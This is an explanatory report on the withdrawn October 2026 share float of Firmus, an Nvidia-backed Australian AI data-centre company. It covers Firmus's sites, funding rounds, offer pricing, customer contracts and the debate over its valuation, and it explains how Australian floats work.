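# The withdrawn stock-market listing of Firmus, an Nvidia-backed AI data-centre company, in October 2026

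## What Firmus does and how a company sells shares to the public

Firmus Technologies is an Australian company that rents Nvidia's AI chips to other companies. On 9 October 2026 it withdrew its initial public offering (IPO, or float), the first sale of its shares to the public. It had sought A$7.1 billion (about US$5 billion), which would have made the float the second-largest in Australian history. The company blamed market volatility for the withdrawal.

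### From Bitcoin to AI data centres

Oliver Curtis, his cousin Tim Rosenfield and his brother-in-law Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine Bitcoin, which means running specialised computers around the clock to earn newly issued coins. Curtis and Rosenfield run the company as co-chief executives, and Curtis owned 13.3 per cent of it when it tried to list. About a decade earlier, a court had convicted him of insider trading, and he served 12 months of a two-year sentence, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026).

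Accounts differ on when Firmus moved into AI. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) dates the move to 2024. The timeline on the company's website, Firmus' *Founded to rethink how AI infrastructure is built, deployed and run*, lists a liquid-cooled data hall in 2021 and an AI service going live in Singapore in 2023, and does not mention Bitcoin. Firmus' *South Australia Community Hub*, a page for residents near its proposed sites in the state, dates its work on AI infrastructure to 2019. Both versions may be partly right, because Bitcoin mining and AI computing pose similar power and cooling problems. But by the company's own dates, it had been selling AI services for only about three of the seven years between 2019 and its attempted float.

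Press reports also disagree about where Firmus is: some call it Singaporean, others Tasmanian. The company gives its headquarters as Sydney.

### Renting out chips

Firmus is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent them out, but as part of a general cloud business. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models. Firmus and Nvidia call a data centre built for GPUs an "AI factory".

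An AI developer first signs an offtake agreement with Firmus, committing to rent capacity that may not yet exist. Firmus then orders systems from Nvidia, puts down deposits, and finds a hall with enough electricity. It owns some halls and leases others. Its Melbourne chips are in a building owned by CDC Data Centres, while in Tasmania it is building its own site. Firmus prefabricates HyperCube, its own package of liquid cooling and electrical equipment, in regional New South Wales and installs it around the chips. The customer starts paying rent when the chips are running.

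Customers, including Meta and OpenAI, rent on take-or-pay contracts lasting several years, which require them to pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. This protects Firmus's income when machines sit idle, as long as the customer can pay. It does not help in the months before the machines work, when Firmus has bills but no rent.

A young neocloud also struggles to get started because its funders, customers and landlords each want the others to commit first, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *How to Price a GPU Loan*. Lenders want to see a signed customer, or a guarantee from one of the giant cloud companies, before they lend. Customers want to see that the neocloud has enough shareholders' money to place deposits on equipment. Shareholders ask whether customers and lenders are already lined up, and data-centre owners are reluctant to lease space until they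 know the same. Neoclouds usually break this circle with money from shareholders, because they never have to repay it. This is a large part of why a business with few sites and many orders would go to the stock market early.

### Seven sites, two of them running

The industry measures data centres by electrical power, in megawatts (MW), because power limits how many chips a site can run. In *What Does Firmus Do?*, an explainer on the investor site Second Order, Sean (2026) counts about 46 MW of Firmus capacity in operation and about 865 MW planned or under construction. The company's own figures agree. In September, Firmus (2026) announced a portfolio of seven AI factories in four countries, two running and five due within 24 months, and customer contracts for more than 900 MW. Sean's figures add up to about 911 MW, so Firmus had found customers for nearly all of its capacity when only about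 5 per cent of it was in operation.

| Site | Size | Status or due date |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 42 MW | Running |
| Singapore | About 4 MW | Running |
| St Leonards, in Launceston, Tasmania | 84 MW | Early 2027 |
| Batam, Indonesia | 360 MW | From the first quarter of 2027 |
| A second site in Tasmania and two in Malaysia | About 421 MW together | By September 2028 |

The 4 MW for Singapore and the 421 MW in the last row are the totals minus the capacity of the other sites. The Singapore figure looks right, because Firmus lists two small locations there, one of them a 3 MW installation in a former basement car park. The second Tasmanian site is harder to identify. ABC News (2026) reported in June that Firmus wanted to build at both Bell Bay, north of Launceston, and Wesley Vale, in the north-west of the state, but the September count of seven can include only one of them.

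Melbourne is the only large site that outsiders can inspect. *Southgate Melbourne* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the site has 41 MW of power for computing and cost US$1.6 billion, or roughly US$39 million a megawatt. At that rate, the five unbuilt sites would cost about US$34 billion, though newer chips and different buildings could make the total much higher or lower.

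The planned size and opening date of St Leonards have already changed. When Firmus raised money for it in September 2025, the company planned to open 44 MW, grow to 90 MW by the end of 2026 and add 300 MW later, according to W.Media's *Firmus raises AUD 330 million for Tasmania AI factory*. By June 2026 the opening had moved to early 2027. Electricity supply should not delay the opening, because the Tasmanian retailer Aurora Energy (2026) signed a contract in March to supply up to 104 MW from November 2026.

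Firmus told Quartz (2026) that its campus on Batam, an island south of Singapore, would go live in the first quarter of 2027. That can only mean the first part of the campus, because Firmus's agreement with Nvidia spreads the chips for the site over 2027 and 2028.

Firmus has also promoted a much bigger Australian programme called Project Southgate, which differs from the seven sites, of which only Melbourne and the two in Tasmania are in Australia. Dina (2026), in *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value*, gives Southgate's target as 1,600 MW across five locations by 2028, at a cost that Firmus puts at A$73.3 billion. Most of that capacity has neither a building nor a customer.

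### Private money before the float

Until October 2026 Firmus had sold shares only in private rounds, in which a company negotiates with a few investors. Each round sets a "post-money" valuation, which is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares that exist after the round. This valuation therefore includes the cash just raised.

Firmus (2025) announced a funding round led by the Sydney fund manager Ellerston Capital in September 2025. Startup Daily's *Roxy Jacenko's husband now has a unicorn data centre startup* reported that other local investors joined it. Another round followed eight weeks later at more than three times the valuation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it in US dollars, and Startup Daily's *AI data centre startup Firmus valuation trebles to $6 billion* (2025) in Australian dollars. Firmus (2026) announced the next round in April, led by the American investment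 firm Coatue and subject to closing conditions. TelecomTV's *Firmus announces fully subscribed US$2bn strategic equity investment* carries the company's release on the August round.

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A$330 million (US$215 million) | A$1.85 billion | Ellerston, Nvidia, Regal, Archibald, Tectonic |
| November 2025 | A$500 million (US$327 million) | A$6 billion (US$3.9 billion) | Nvidia, Ellerston |
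| April 2026 | US$505 million | US$5.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia |
| August 2026 | US$2 billion | Above US$10.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone, Jane Street |

The table is probably incomplete. In April Firmus said it had raised US$1.35 billion in equity over the previous six months, but the first three rounds total only about US$1.05 billion. Nvidia, which sells Firmus its chips, bought shares in all four rounds.

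The valuation nearly doubled between April and August, but these are post-money figures, and the August one includes US$2 billion in cash from the new investors. Without that cash the company was worth about US$8.5 billion, some 55 per cent more than in April, which is still a very fast rise for four months. Levi (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO* that the float was to take the valuation to US$30.6 billion, nearly three times the August level.

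In February 2026, Firmus also signed a US$10 billion loan facility with funds led by the investment firm Blackstone, to buy computing equipment for Melbourne and later sites, according to its lawyers, Milbank (2026). Lenders under this kind of facility pay out money as the borrower needs it, and they have first claim on the assets if the borrower fails to repay.

### Two ways to value a company

With that much debt, it matters whether a headline figure is the company's equity valuation or its enterprise value. The equity valuation is the share price times the number of shares, which is what the owners' stake is worth. The enterprise value is the equity valuation plus net debt (borrowings minus cash), which is what the whole business is worth to owners and lenders together.

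An invented company has 100 million shares at A$5 each, so its equity valuation is A$500 million. It has borrowed A$400 million and holds A$100 million in cash, so its net debt is A$300 million and its enterprise value is A$800 million. If it then sells 20 million new shares at A$5 and keeps the A$100 million as cash, its equity valuation rises to A$600 million and its net debt falls to A$200 million. The enterprise value stays at A$800 million because the business has not changed, though shareholders' money now funds a larger share of it.

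Next it borrows A$1 billion and spends it all on chips. If the chips are worth what they cost, the enterprise value rises to A$1.8 billion and the equity valuation stays at A$600 million. But the shareholders' position is now much riskier. If rents for AI chips weaken and the business loses a fifth of its value, the enterprise value falls to A$1.44 billion. The company still owes a net A$1.2 billion, which leaves A$240 million for shareholders, 60 per cent less than before.

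Firmus's valuation of US$30.6 billion, or about A$43.7 billion, was for its equity. The company also planned to borrow around US$30 billion to build its data centres.

### How a float works

A company that wants to list on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) begins by hiring banks as joint lead managers, which run the offering and sell it to investors. Firmus had four: Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Australian broker Morgans Financial. Joint lead managers take the company's executives to meet fund managers, often before there is a price. Firmus held its first such meetings in mid-September, when it had not announced a price or a listing date.

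The banks use what they learn in those meetings to draw up a term sheet, a short document that gives the number of shares on offer, a price or price range, and a timetable. Fund managers respond with indicative orders, which are not binding. A fund can reduce or withdraw its order later without penalty, and one that expects to receive only half the shares it asks for has a reason to ask for double. Early orders can therefore add up to much more than investors eventually spend.

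The bookbuild is the more serious test. Over one or more days, investors bid by telling the banks how many shares they want and at what price. Suppose a company is offering 100 million shares and hopes to sell them at A$5 each. Investors bid for 70 million at A$5, and for another 50 million only if the price is A$4.50 or lower. The banks would be left with 30 million unsold shares at A$5, but would have bids for 120 million at A$4.50. That is enough to sell every share, so bankers would say the book is "covered" at that price.

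The company's board then sets the price, on the banks' advice. In this example it can sell all the shares at A$4.50 and raise A$450 million, or sell 70 million shares at A$5 and raise A$350 million. It can also call off the float. The board may have to accept the lower price if the company has large bills coming, but can refuse it if the company has other sources of money.

Members of the public buy shares through a prospectus, the legal document that sets out the company's accounts, plans and risks. The company lodges it with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. The company ordinarily cannot accept applications for the first seven days, so that ASIC and investors have time to find faults in the prospectus. In many Australian floats, the big funds bid before the company lodges the prospectus, which then carries a final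 price. In others, the prospectus gives only a price range and the funds bid afterwards.

The banks and the company then allocate the shares, reducing orders if investors have asked for more than are on offer. Investors then pay for their shares. Sometimes the banks also underwrite the offer, which means they promise to buy any shares that other investors do not, though they seldom sign this promise until they are fairly sure of the demand.

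The company no longer controls the share price once trading begins. Anyone who paid A$5 in the float can see within minutes whether others will pay as much, so fund managers usually want to buy at a little below what they think the shares are worth. A company can withdraw its float until it has issued the shares, and Firmus did so about two weeks before its planned listing.

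## The offer and its withdrawal, September to October 2026

Firmus first planned a smaller float. In April 2026 it was aiming to raise US$2 billion on the ASX in June or July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO after locking in $505m equity* (2026), which described that month's private round as the company's last before listing. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Australian Financial Review, said executives were expected to start pitching the float to investors on 7 April, so some fund managers may already have known the company before the September meetings. Firmus did not list in June or July. In August it raised the same amount, US$2 billion, from private investors, and by October it was seeking about two and a half times as much from the public.

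### The terms

On Thursday 1 October Firmus set a price of A$11 a share. It wanted to raise A$7.1 billion by selling about 645 million shares. Trading was due to start on 23 October. *Australia's Firmus prices shares to raise $5 billion, term sheet shows* (Murdoch, 2026), a Reuters report, put the equity valuation at US$30.6 billion. The float would have been the second-largest in Australian history, after the 1997 sale of shares in Telstra, the national telephone company, which raised US$10 billion. Only SpaceX and the chipmakers CXMT and Cerebras had raised more worldwide in 2026 than Firmus sought.

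The valuation implies just under 4 billion shares, so buyers in the float would have owned about 16 per cent of the company. Up to 58 per cent of the existing shares would have been free to trade from the first day, according to The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026).

Firmus would have been worth more than the supermarket chain Coles or the insurer QBE, and The Queenslander counted only about 15 larger companies on the exchange. The Bull's *Firmus IPO (ASX: AIF) Locks In Shares At A$11* (2026) predicted that Firmus would be large enough for fast entry into the S&P/ASX 100 and 200, the main indices of large Australian shares. Funds that copy an index have to buy shares in every company in it, even if their managers think the price is too high. But these funds would have bought at or shortly after listing, so the four joint lead managers still had to raise A$7.1 billion from investors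 who had no obligation to buy.

Information Age reported that Firmus planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the money on servers and their deployment in Tasmania and South-East Asia. The Bull said the money was mainly for buying GPUs for Batam, where Firmus is building alongside the data-centre company DayOne and wants to install up to 170,000 of them. The two reports are compatible, because the GPUs come inside servers and Batam is by far the largest site. At Melbourne's estimated cost of US$39 million a megawatt, A$4.4 billion would pay for about 78 MW, less than a tenth of what Firmus still had to build. Lenders would have had to fund most of the rest.

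Information Age gives the cost of the five new sites as US$51 billion in one place and "$51 billion" in another, which in an Australian article normally means Australian dollars. The Australian figure is more plausible, because the planned borrowing of around US$30 billion and the float's US$5 billion total US$35 billion, or roughly A$50 billion. If so, the float would have paid for about a seventh of the programme.

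### Why the reported sizes differ

Reports put the offer at US$5 billion, US$5.5 billion or A$7.1 billion. At the exchange rate Murdoch used, A$1.4384 to the US dollar, A$11 is US$7.65 and A$7.1 billion is US$4.94 billion, which most reports round to US$5 billion.

The US$5.5 billion includes up to US$500 million from an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which lets the banks sell more shares than the basic offer contains, in this case up to about 65 million more. If the price then falls below the offer price, the banks buy shares on the exchange to cover the extra ones they sold, which helps to hold the price up. If the price rises, they instead buy new shares from the company at the offer price, and the company keeps the money. Firmus would therefore have raised the full US$5.5 billion only if its shares had held their offer price.

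Firmus was trying to raise about US$5.5 billion in October, including the greenshoe. Reports from April gave the same figure as the valuation of the entire company after the funding round led by Coatue.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A$7.1 billion | The basic offer |
| US$4.94 billion, or about US$5 billion | The basic offer in US dollars |
| US$5.5 billion, in October | The basic offer plus the greenshoe |
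| US$5.5 billion, in April | The equity valuation after the April private round |
| US$30.6 billion, or about A$44 billion | The equity valuation at A$11 a share |
| About US$60 billion | The enterprise value at A$11 a share |

Australian reports usually give the equity valuation as A$43.7 billion, while converting US$30.6 billion at Murdoch's rate gives A$44 billion. A slightly different exchange rate from another day would explain the gap of less than 1 per cent.

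Murdoch reports that analysts at the banks running the float estimated Firmus's debt at about US$30 billion, and adds this to the equity valuation to get an enterprise value of about US$60 billion. Firmus cannot have spent US$30 billion by October, with only 46 MW in operation. The estimate makes sense as the borrowing it would need to build all seven sites, which is also how The Queenslander describes it. The US$60 billion is therefore closer to a value for the business Firmus hoped to have in 2028 than for the one that existed when the shares went on sale.

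### Pricing and the first bids, 1 to 6 October

Firmus fixed its price before the formal bookbuild, as Australian companies usually do, so fund managers had to decide how many shares to buy at A$11. If demand at that price was too low, the banks could not use the bids to set a lower one, as they can when a company offers a price range. They would have to renegotiate with every investor, including the funds that had already agreed to pay A$11.

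The bookbuild was to run from Tuesday 6 October to Friday 9 October. Indicative orders exceeded the size of the offer, according to the term sheet, and Firmus brought the close forward to Thursday 8 October. The Bull took the change as a sign of strong demand. The earlier close also gave the banks one day less to find buyers if the early orders shrank.

### The end of the CDC partnership

On the day the bookbuild opened, Greg Boorer, the founder of CDC Data Centres, disclosed that CDC and Firmus had abandoned their partnership to build AI data centres around Australia. He said the two sides were "misaligned", according to Information Age. Curtis replied that the companies had agreed earlier in the year not to proceed.

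CDC, Firmus and Nvidia had announced the partnership in October 2025. CDC is a Canberra-based developer that owns the building housing Firmus's Melbourne chips. A notice to the New Zealand stock exchange, NZX's *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (2025), describes the first stage as about 40 MW of CDC capacity in Melbourne, with delivery expected to start by April 2026. That stage went ahead, and the Melbourne site is now the only large one Firmus has running.

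The later stages were far bigger. Startup Daily's *Green-powered AI data centre plan goes national with $73.3 billion project* describes an initial A$4.5 billion deal covering Tasmania and Melbourne, followed by a national programme in which CDC would provide the data-centre infrastructure. IT Brief Australia lists the locations as Tasmania, Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney and Perth. Capital Brief reported that Firmus's November 2025 funding round was meant to help the programme reach its target of 1.6 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of A$73.3 billion.

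All of this was called Project Southgate, which made the news of the split easy to misread. The name first referred to the Tasmanian project and later covered the national one as well. On the eve of the bookbuild, The Bull was still using it for 430 MW at three sites in northern Tasmania. Boorer was talking about the national programme, and his announcement did not remove Melbourne or the two Tasmanian sites in the September portfolio.

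Firmus did lose its partner for a great deal of possible growth. Its three Australian sites account for at most about 550 MW, even if the second Tasmanian site takes all of the 421 MW it shares with the two Malaysian sites. That leaves more than 1,000 MW of the Southgate target without a site in the September portfolio. The seven sites roughly covered Firmus's customer contracts, so those contracts did not depend on the missing capacity. Investors who valued Firmus only on the contracts therefore had little reason to change their bids because of CDC, but those who were also paying for a national network had good reason to.

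Boorer and Curtis agree that the partnership was over, and Curtis may well be right about when it ended. If so, Firmus knew when it set the price that it would have to expand in Australia without CDC. But any fund manager who had not heard about the split learned of it from CDC on the first day of bidding. In April, The Next Web still reported that Firmus planned 1.6 gigawatts across Australia by 2028. Curtis did not say in which month the decision to end the partnership was made, so that plan may still have been current, or Firmus may have kept the target after losing CDC as a partner.

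Information Age dates the first signs of trouble with the float to Boorer's disclosure. The banks began taking formal bids the same day, so the timing does not show whether the disclosure caused the trouble. Even without it, the banks might have found that too few investors would pay A$11.

### A$9, then A$8.25

Information Age reported that by the night of Wednesday 7 October, the team running the float was considering cutting the price to A$9 after a poor response from investors. The Australian and the Australian Financial Review then reported that the bankers had tried to save the listing with a price of around A$8.25. The Queenslander notes that both newspapers relied on anonymous sources. Firmus never announced either price, so it is uncertain how firm the proposals were or how many shares investors would have bought at those prices.

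The effect of a cut depends on whether Firmus sold the same number of shares or still tried to raise the same amount of money. The values in the second column are based on a sale of the original 645 million shares.

| Price per share | Equity valuation | Raised from 645 million shares | Shares needed to raise A$7.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$11 | US$30.6 billion | A$7.1 billion | 645 million |
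| A$9 | US$25 billion | A$5.8 billion | 789 million |
| A$8.25 | US$23 billion | A$5.3 billion | 861 million |

At A$8.25 the price was down by a quarter, but the company would still have been worth more than twice its August valuation of US$10.5 billion. Selling 861 million shares to raise the full US$4.94 billion would have increased the total number of shares and brought Firmus's equity valuation to about US$24 billion. Subtracting the new shareholders' cash leaves about US$19 billion for the existing owners' shares, some 80 per cent above the valuation two months earlier.

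The price cut would have made existing owners' shares worth about A$9 billion less than at A$11 each, and reduced their combined stake in the company from about 84 to 79 per cent. Curtis, who owned 13.3 per cent before the float, had as much reason as any other owner to dislike the cut.

Firmus could have limited the dilution by selling only 645 million shares at A$8.25 and accepting A$5.3 billion. That would have been A$1.8 billion short of its target, but more than the A$4.4 billion it had set aside for servers and deployment, its main planned use of the money. The published reports do not establish whether the bankers had enough buyers at that price. If they did, the board turned down a price it disliked. If they did not, the board had much less choice.

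### Maas Group's shares

Maas Group, a listed industrial company from Dubbo in New South Wales, supplied Firmus and owned 3.2 per cent of it. On Thursday 8 October, as reports spread that the banks could not find buyers for Firmus shares at A$11, Maas shares fell by more than 20 per cent to A$4.96, their lowest price in over two months. When the ASX asked for an explanation, Maas attributed the fall to speculation about whether the Firmus float would go ahead.

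The size of Maas's stake in Firmus helps to explain why Maas shares fell so far. The 3.2 per cent stake would have been worth about A$1.2 billion at the float price, if that percentage refers to the shares that existed before the offer, compared with about A$480 million at the August valuation. Investors who had bought Maas as an early way into the float had to reconsider about A$700 million of expected gains. They also had to consider Maas's sales, since Firmus might order less from its suppliers if it was short of money. The fall in Maas shares reflected both concerns, so it is a poor guide to what investors thought Firmus was worth.

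The bookbuild closed that day without a confirmed price.

### The withdrawal

Firmus withdrew the offer on the morning of Friday 9 October, citing "recent market volatility and prevailing market conditions". The board had decided that the price and other conditions it could get "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the company's business" or its prospects for long-term growth. It therefore considered going ahead "not in the best interests of the company and its shareholders". Firmus said it would look for private capital and consider other options in public and private markets.

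By referring to terms on which the offer could proceed, the board implied that some deal was available and that it had rejected the price or another condition. This fits the newspaper reports of a cut to A$8.25, though a board with too few bids at any price might have chosen the same words. The board gave no figures for the orders and did not mention CDC in its statement. It blamed the market for the poor terms, but Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*, reported lukewarm demand for Firmus while the AI boom was still driving global markets.

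"Clearly, demand's not there," Rob Talevski, who runs the Australian arm of the share-trading platform Webull, told the news agency AAP. The day before, he had called a withdrawal a disaster "in a sense", but thought that markets had short memories and that Firmus could return later at a lower valuation. Maas shares dropped another 6.65 per cent on Friday, and The Bull put their fall for the week at 32 per cent.

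## The case that the price was fair

Even as it withdrew the float, Firmus's board maintained that the company was worth more than investors were offering. The argument for A$11 a share was that a fair price in 2026 had to include future earnings. Meta and OpenAI had signed multi-year contracts with Firmus, and AI developers wanted more computing than existing data centres could supply. Firmus could therefore expect to fill its planned sites, which were supposed to earn about US$5 billion a year within five years.

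Firmus's past results could not justify the price. In the year to June 2026 it lost US$68.2 million on revenue of US$50.8 million, according to Sean. If the argument for the price is right, those figures matter little because Firmus had hardly begun to operate that year.

### What the customers signed

In March, Firmus (2026) announced a "multi-billion dollar" contract with an unnamed global technology company for about 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Melbourne. The customer was almost certainly Meta, since Reuters' *Meta taps Australia’s Firmus for AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia* (2026) places Meta's GB300 systems at that site.

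Meta's contract for South-East Asia followed on 29 September, two days before Firmus set its price. It covers computing for research and for developing and training models. Meta can expand the contract but does not have to, so only the capacity it has reserved is secure income for Firmus.

OpenAI agreed on 8 September to take capacity at two sites in Malaysia. Firmus called OpenAI an "anchor customer" and counted the deal towards its total of more than 900 MW. But the wording in the same announcement, that OpenAI "will contract" the capacity, leaves some doubt about how much was binding on the day.

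| Customer | Announced | Site | Size | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, almost certainly | March 2026 | Melbourne | About 18,400 chips | "Long-term" | "Multi-billion dollar" |
| Smaller AI companies and others | June 2026 | Batam | Up to 360 MW | Forecast covers six years | US$25–30 billion |
| OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | Two in Malaysia | At most about 421 MW | "Multi-year" | Undisclosed |
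| Meta | 29 September 2026 | South-East Asia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The Batam figures come from Firmus (2026). The company expected the money to come from "committed offtake agreements". The upper limit for OpenAI is the combined size of the two Malaysian sites and the second Tasmanian site.

It is unclear how Meta's September contract fits into Firmus's portfolio. Three weeks before announcing the contract, Firmus already had customers for more than 900 of its 911 MW. Either the 900 MW already included Meta's new capacity, or Meta was taking space that Firmus had meant for others, or Firmus would need to build more. In the first case, an investor who added the contract to the September total would have counted the same capacity twice.

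### What take-or-pay terms protect

Suppose a customer signs a take-or-pay contract for 1,000 chips for five years at US$3 an hour each. It owes about US$26 million a year, however much it uses the chips. If the market rent falls to US$2 and the customer needs only 600 chips, it still owes US$26 million a year. A neocloud renting out the same chips by the hour would take in about US$10.5 million. The contract moves the risk of falling rents and weak demand from Firmus to the customer, which is why investors will pay more for a dollar of take-or-pay revenue than for a dollar of hourly rent.

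Such contracts also help Firmus to borrow. According to Milbank (2026), Firmus can draw on the US$10 billion loan facility against signed long-term contracts with the giant cloud companies and other "blue-chip" AI customers. Once Meta signs a contract, Firmus can therefore borrow money for chips long before Meta pays any rent.

But the customer owes nothing for chips that Firmus has not delivered. St Leonards, where Firmus planned to install about 36,800 GB300 chips, was already running late. A delay of a few months postpones the rent, while a long one may entitle the customer to compensation or to end the contract, depending on its terms. Revenue can lag far behind a signed contract. Firmus announced the Melbourne contract in March, but its accounts show Australian revenue of only US$1,327 for the year to June 2026, according to an ABC report that Sean cites.

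Take-or-pay terms also protect Firmus only if the customer stays solvent. Meta has a large advertising business to pay its rent from. The younger AI companies that Firmus wants at Batam are a greater risk. According to Firmus's June announcement, they often need computing faster than the capital market can support, and Nvidia agreed to provide credit support there for that reason. A contract also doesn't fix what Firmus spends on construction and electricity, or what an ageing chip will rent for when the term ends.

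### How much revenue was under contract

The published totals for contracted revenue differ by more than US$50 billion. Sean gives US$19.4 billion from the directors' letter in the annual accounts, and a reported US$72.8 billion from the offer document. Information Age reports that Firmus claimed "$20 billion in combined contract revenue" once all its sites were online by 2028.

The $20 billion is probably in Australian dollars, since the plain dollar sign means that for the cost of the new sites. That would make it about US$14 billion, not a rounded version of the directors' US$19.4 billion. Firmus had already told fund managers in April to expect US$14 billion in revenue "relatively soon", according to The Australian Financial Review's *Firmus Talks Up Data Centre Sale-and-Leasebacks in IPO Pitch* (2026).

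US$14 billion makes sense as one year's revenue with every site running. The US$72.8 billion would then be a little over five years of revenue, a plausible length for these contracts. As a separate check, Batam's US$25–30 billion over six years works out to US$69–83 million per megawatt. At that rate, all 911 MW would bring in US$63–76 billion. The offer document's US$72.8 billion falls within that range, so it may well be the value of every contract over its full term. It could also include some revenue from expansion options, which would make it less certain than the word "contracted" implies.

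The directors' US$19.4 billion must be a narrower count, because the company's own forecast valued Batam alone at more than that. Sean describes the figure as covering future contracts with big technology companies, which would exclude Batam's smaller customers. The accounts also cover a year that ended before the OpenAI deal. But at Batam's rate, US$19.4 billion would pay for at least 230 MW, and the older sites in Melbourne, Singapore and St Leonards total 130 MW. The directors may have included part of a later contract, or the older sites may command higher rents.

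| Figure | Where it appeared | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| US$9.1 billion | Pitch to fund managers, April 2026 | Expected revenue, mostly from two customers |
| US$25–30 billion | Company announcement, June 2026 | Committed customers at Batam over six years |
| US$19.4 billion | Directors' letter, accounts to June 2026 | Some or all contracts with big technology companies |
| A$20 billion, or about US$14 billion | Press report, October 2026 | One year's revenue with all sites running |
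| US$72.8 billion | Offer document, as reported | All contracts over their full length |

Both large totals could be accurate on these readings, but they would give a buyer very different ideas of how much income was secure. Nobody could choose between them without knowing which customers and conditions each one covered.

### Whether demand exceeded supply

Firmus's contracts would eventually run out, and it hoped to build more sites than it had announced, so the price relied on AI computing remaining scarce. Robert Yin of Coatue, which led the April round and invested again in August, told CFOtech Australia that AI demand was "accelerating faster than the infrastructure required to support it". Nico Caprez of Nvidia also described demand as accelerating across Asia-Pacific. Both men worked for shareholders in Firmus, and Nvidia also sold the company its chips.

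OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the Malaysian sites would help serve growing demand for its products in the region. OpenAI had an interest in promoting its own growth, but it was also agreeing to pay for the capacity, which makes its view of demand more persuasive than an investor's. The best evidence is that Firmus had customers for nearly all its planned capacity before it had built most of it.

Other neoclouds were also signing large contracts. Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* that Nscale, a two-year-old London company, had US$51 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn. Customers committing such sums to companies this new probably could not get enough computing from more established ones.

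Nscale's success also means that Firmus had competitors for the same customers. According to Dina, developers in South-East Asia were planning four times the data-centre capacity already in operation there, and most of a 6,000 MW pipeline was in Malaysia, where OpenAI's sites would be. Developers plan on that scale because they expect strong demand, but if they build most of it, the shortage could ease before Firmus's first contracts come up for renewal.

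### From revenue to a valuation

Batam could not produce US$5 billion a year of earnings by itself, because its committed customers would pay between US$4.2 billion and US$5 billion a year and Firmus's costs there would come out of that. The forecast therefore also depended on the Malaysian and Tasmanian sites opening and filling their capacity.

How much the US$5 billion is worth depends on which costs the forecaster deducted. Companies with expensive equipment often quote EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. This excludes interest on loans and the falling value of the chips, two of a neocloud's largest costs. Because EBITDA excludes interest, investors compare it with enterprise value, which includes debt. Firmus's enterprise value of about US$60 billion would be 12 times EBITDA of US$5 billion. If the US$5 billion were net profit, after all costs, investors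 would compare it with the equity valuation of US$30.6 billion, which is about six times as much. The figure is more likely to be EBITDA, since the company was planning to borrow so heavily, and that makes the shares look much less like a bargain.

Morgan Stanley, one of the joint lead managers, suggested that Firmus could be worth US$65 billion to US$90 billion. Information Age, which reported the range, gives no method for it and does not specify whether it refers to the shares or the whole business. If it was an equity valuation, the float price of A$11 was 53 to 66 per cent below Morgan Stanley's estimate. A board confident in that estimate would have had little reason to sell at that price.

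Morgan Stanley's range makes more sense as an enterprise value, which includes debt. According to Murdoch, the banks' analysts estimated that debt at roughly US$30 billion. Subtracting it leaves between US$35 billion and US$60 billion for shareholders. The float price was about 13 per cent below the bottom of that range, much closer to the modest discount that fund managers usually want. Morgan Stanley was helping to sell the shares, so its valuation was hardly an independent opinion on either reading.

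### Why the price rose so much after August

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*, reported the funding round on 7 August, eight weeks before Firmus set its float price. The rise in valuation from US$10.5 billion to US$30.6 billion includes the cash investors would have put in through the float. Without that cash, the float price of A$11 a share valued the company at about US$25.7 billion, 2.4 times the August figure.

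OpenAI's contract can account for much of this. The Melbourne, Singapore, St Leonards and Batam sites total 490 MW, and the September portfolio totalled 911 MW. If the company's value had grown in line with its planned capacity, it would have risen from US$10.5 billion to about US$19.5 billion. This assumption is generous because the added sites still had to be built and the OpenAI deal did not provide the money to build them. Some of the added capacity was also in Tasmania, where Firmus had been talking about further sites since June. Even so, the calculation leaves about US$6 billion of the rise unexplained.

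Some of the remainder may come from the advantage of listed shares, which investors can sell on any trading day. Investors who bought in August could not count on selling until Firmus floated, so they had reason to demand a lower price. Meta's September contract may also have raised the price, though the size of the contract is unknown.

Firmus's supporters could also argue that August's price was too low. The August investors knew about the Batam deal, which Firmus had announced in June and which involved Nvidia, but they paid only about 60 per cent more per share than investors in the previous round. In Capital Brief's *Pick a side*, Shaun Weick of WAM, an Australian fund manager that backed the August round, thought Batam would triple Firmus's annualised revenue and leave "substantial upside". If he was right, part of October's price increase reflected a contract Firmus already had in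 August.

John Pearce of the pension fund UniSuper drew the opposite conclusion. He doubted that Firmus could reach a $30 billion revenue target, which was probably the top of the Batam forecast, and said there was "too much about the business we don't know".

The August sale is some evidence against the idea that Firmus was cheap. Its owners gave up about 19 per cent of the company for US$2 billion, a stake that would have been worth about US$4.9 billion at the float price. They may have needed the money too soon to wait for OpenAI to sign, or thought US$10.5 billion was a reasonable price for the whole company at the time.

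## The case that the price was too high

According to The Queenslander, critics questioned Firmus's valuation because the company was still starting up and had built only a fraction of its data centres. Levi, citing Reuters, adds that investors worried about how much money Firmus needed, its short operating history, the risks of its building programme and the terms for existing shareholders.

Four firms objected on the record. The Australian fund manager Merlon thought Firmus's operating and planned sites did not justify the price. Morningstar, an investment research firm, saw signs of a boom and pointed out that the company's debt would be about six times its forecast earnings. Katana, another fund manager, thought too much had to go right, but that the shares might suit a short-term trade. Blackwattle, also a fund manager, had no confidence that Firmus would deliver its plans. It preferred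 Goodman Group, a large listed property company that builds warehouses and data centres, but would not bet against Firmus.

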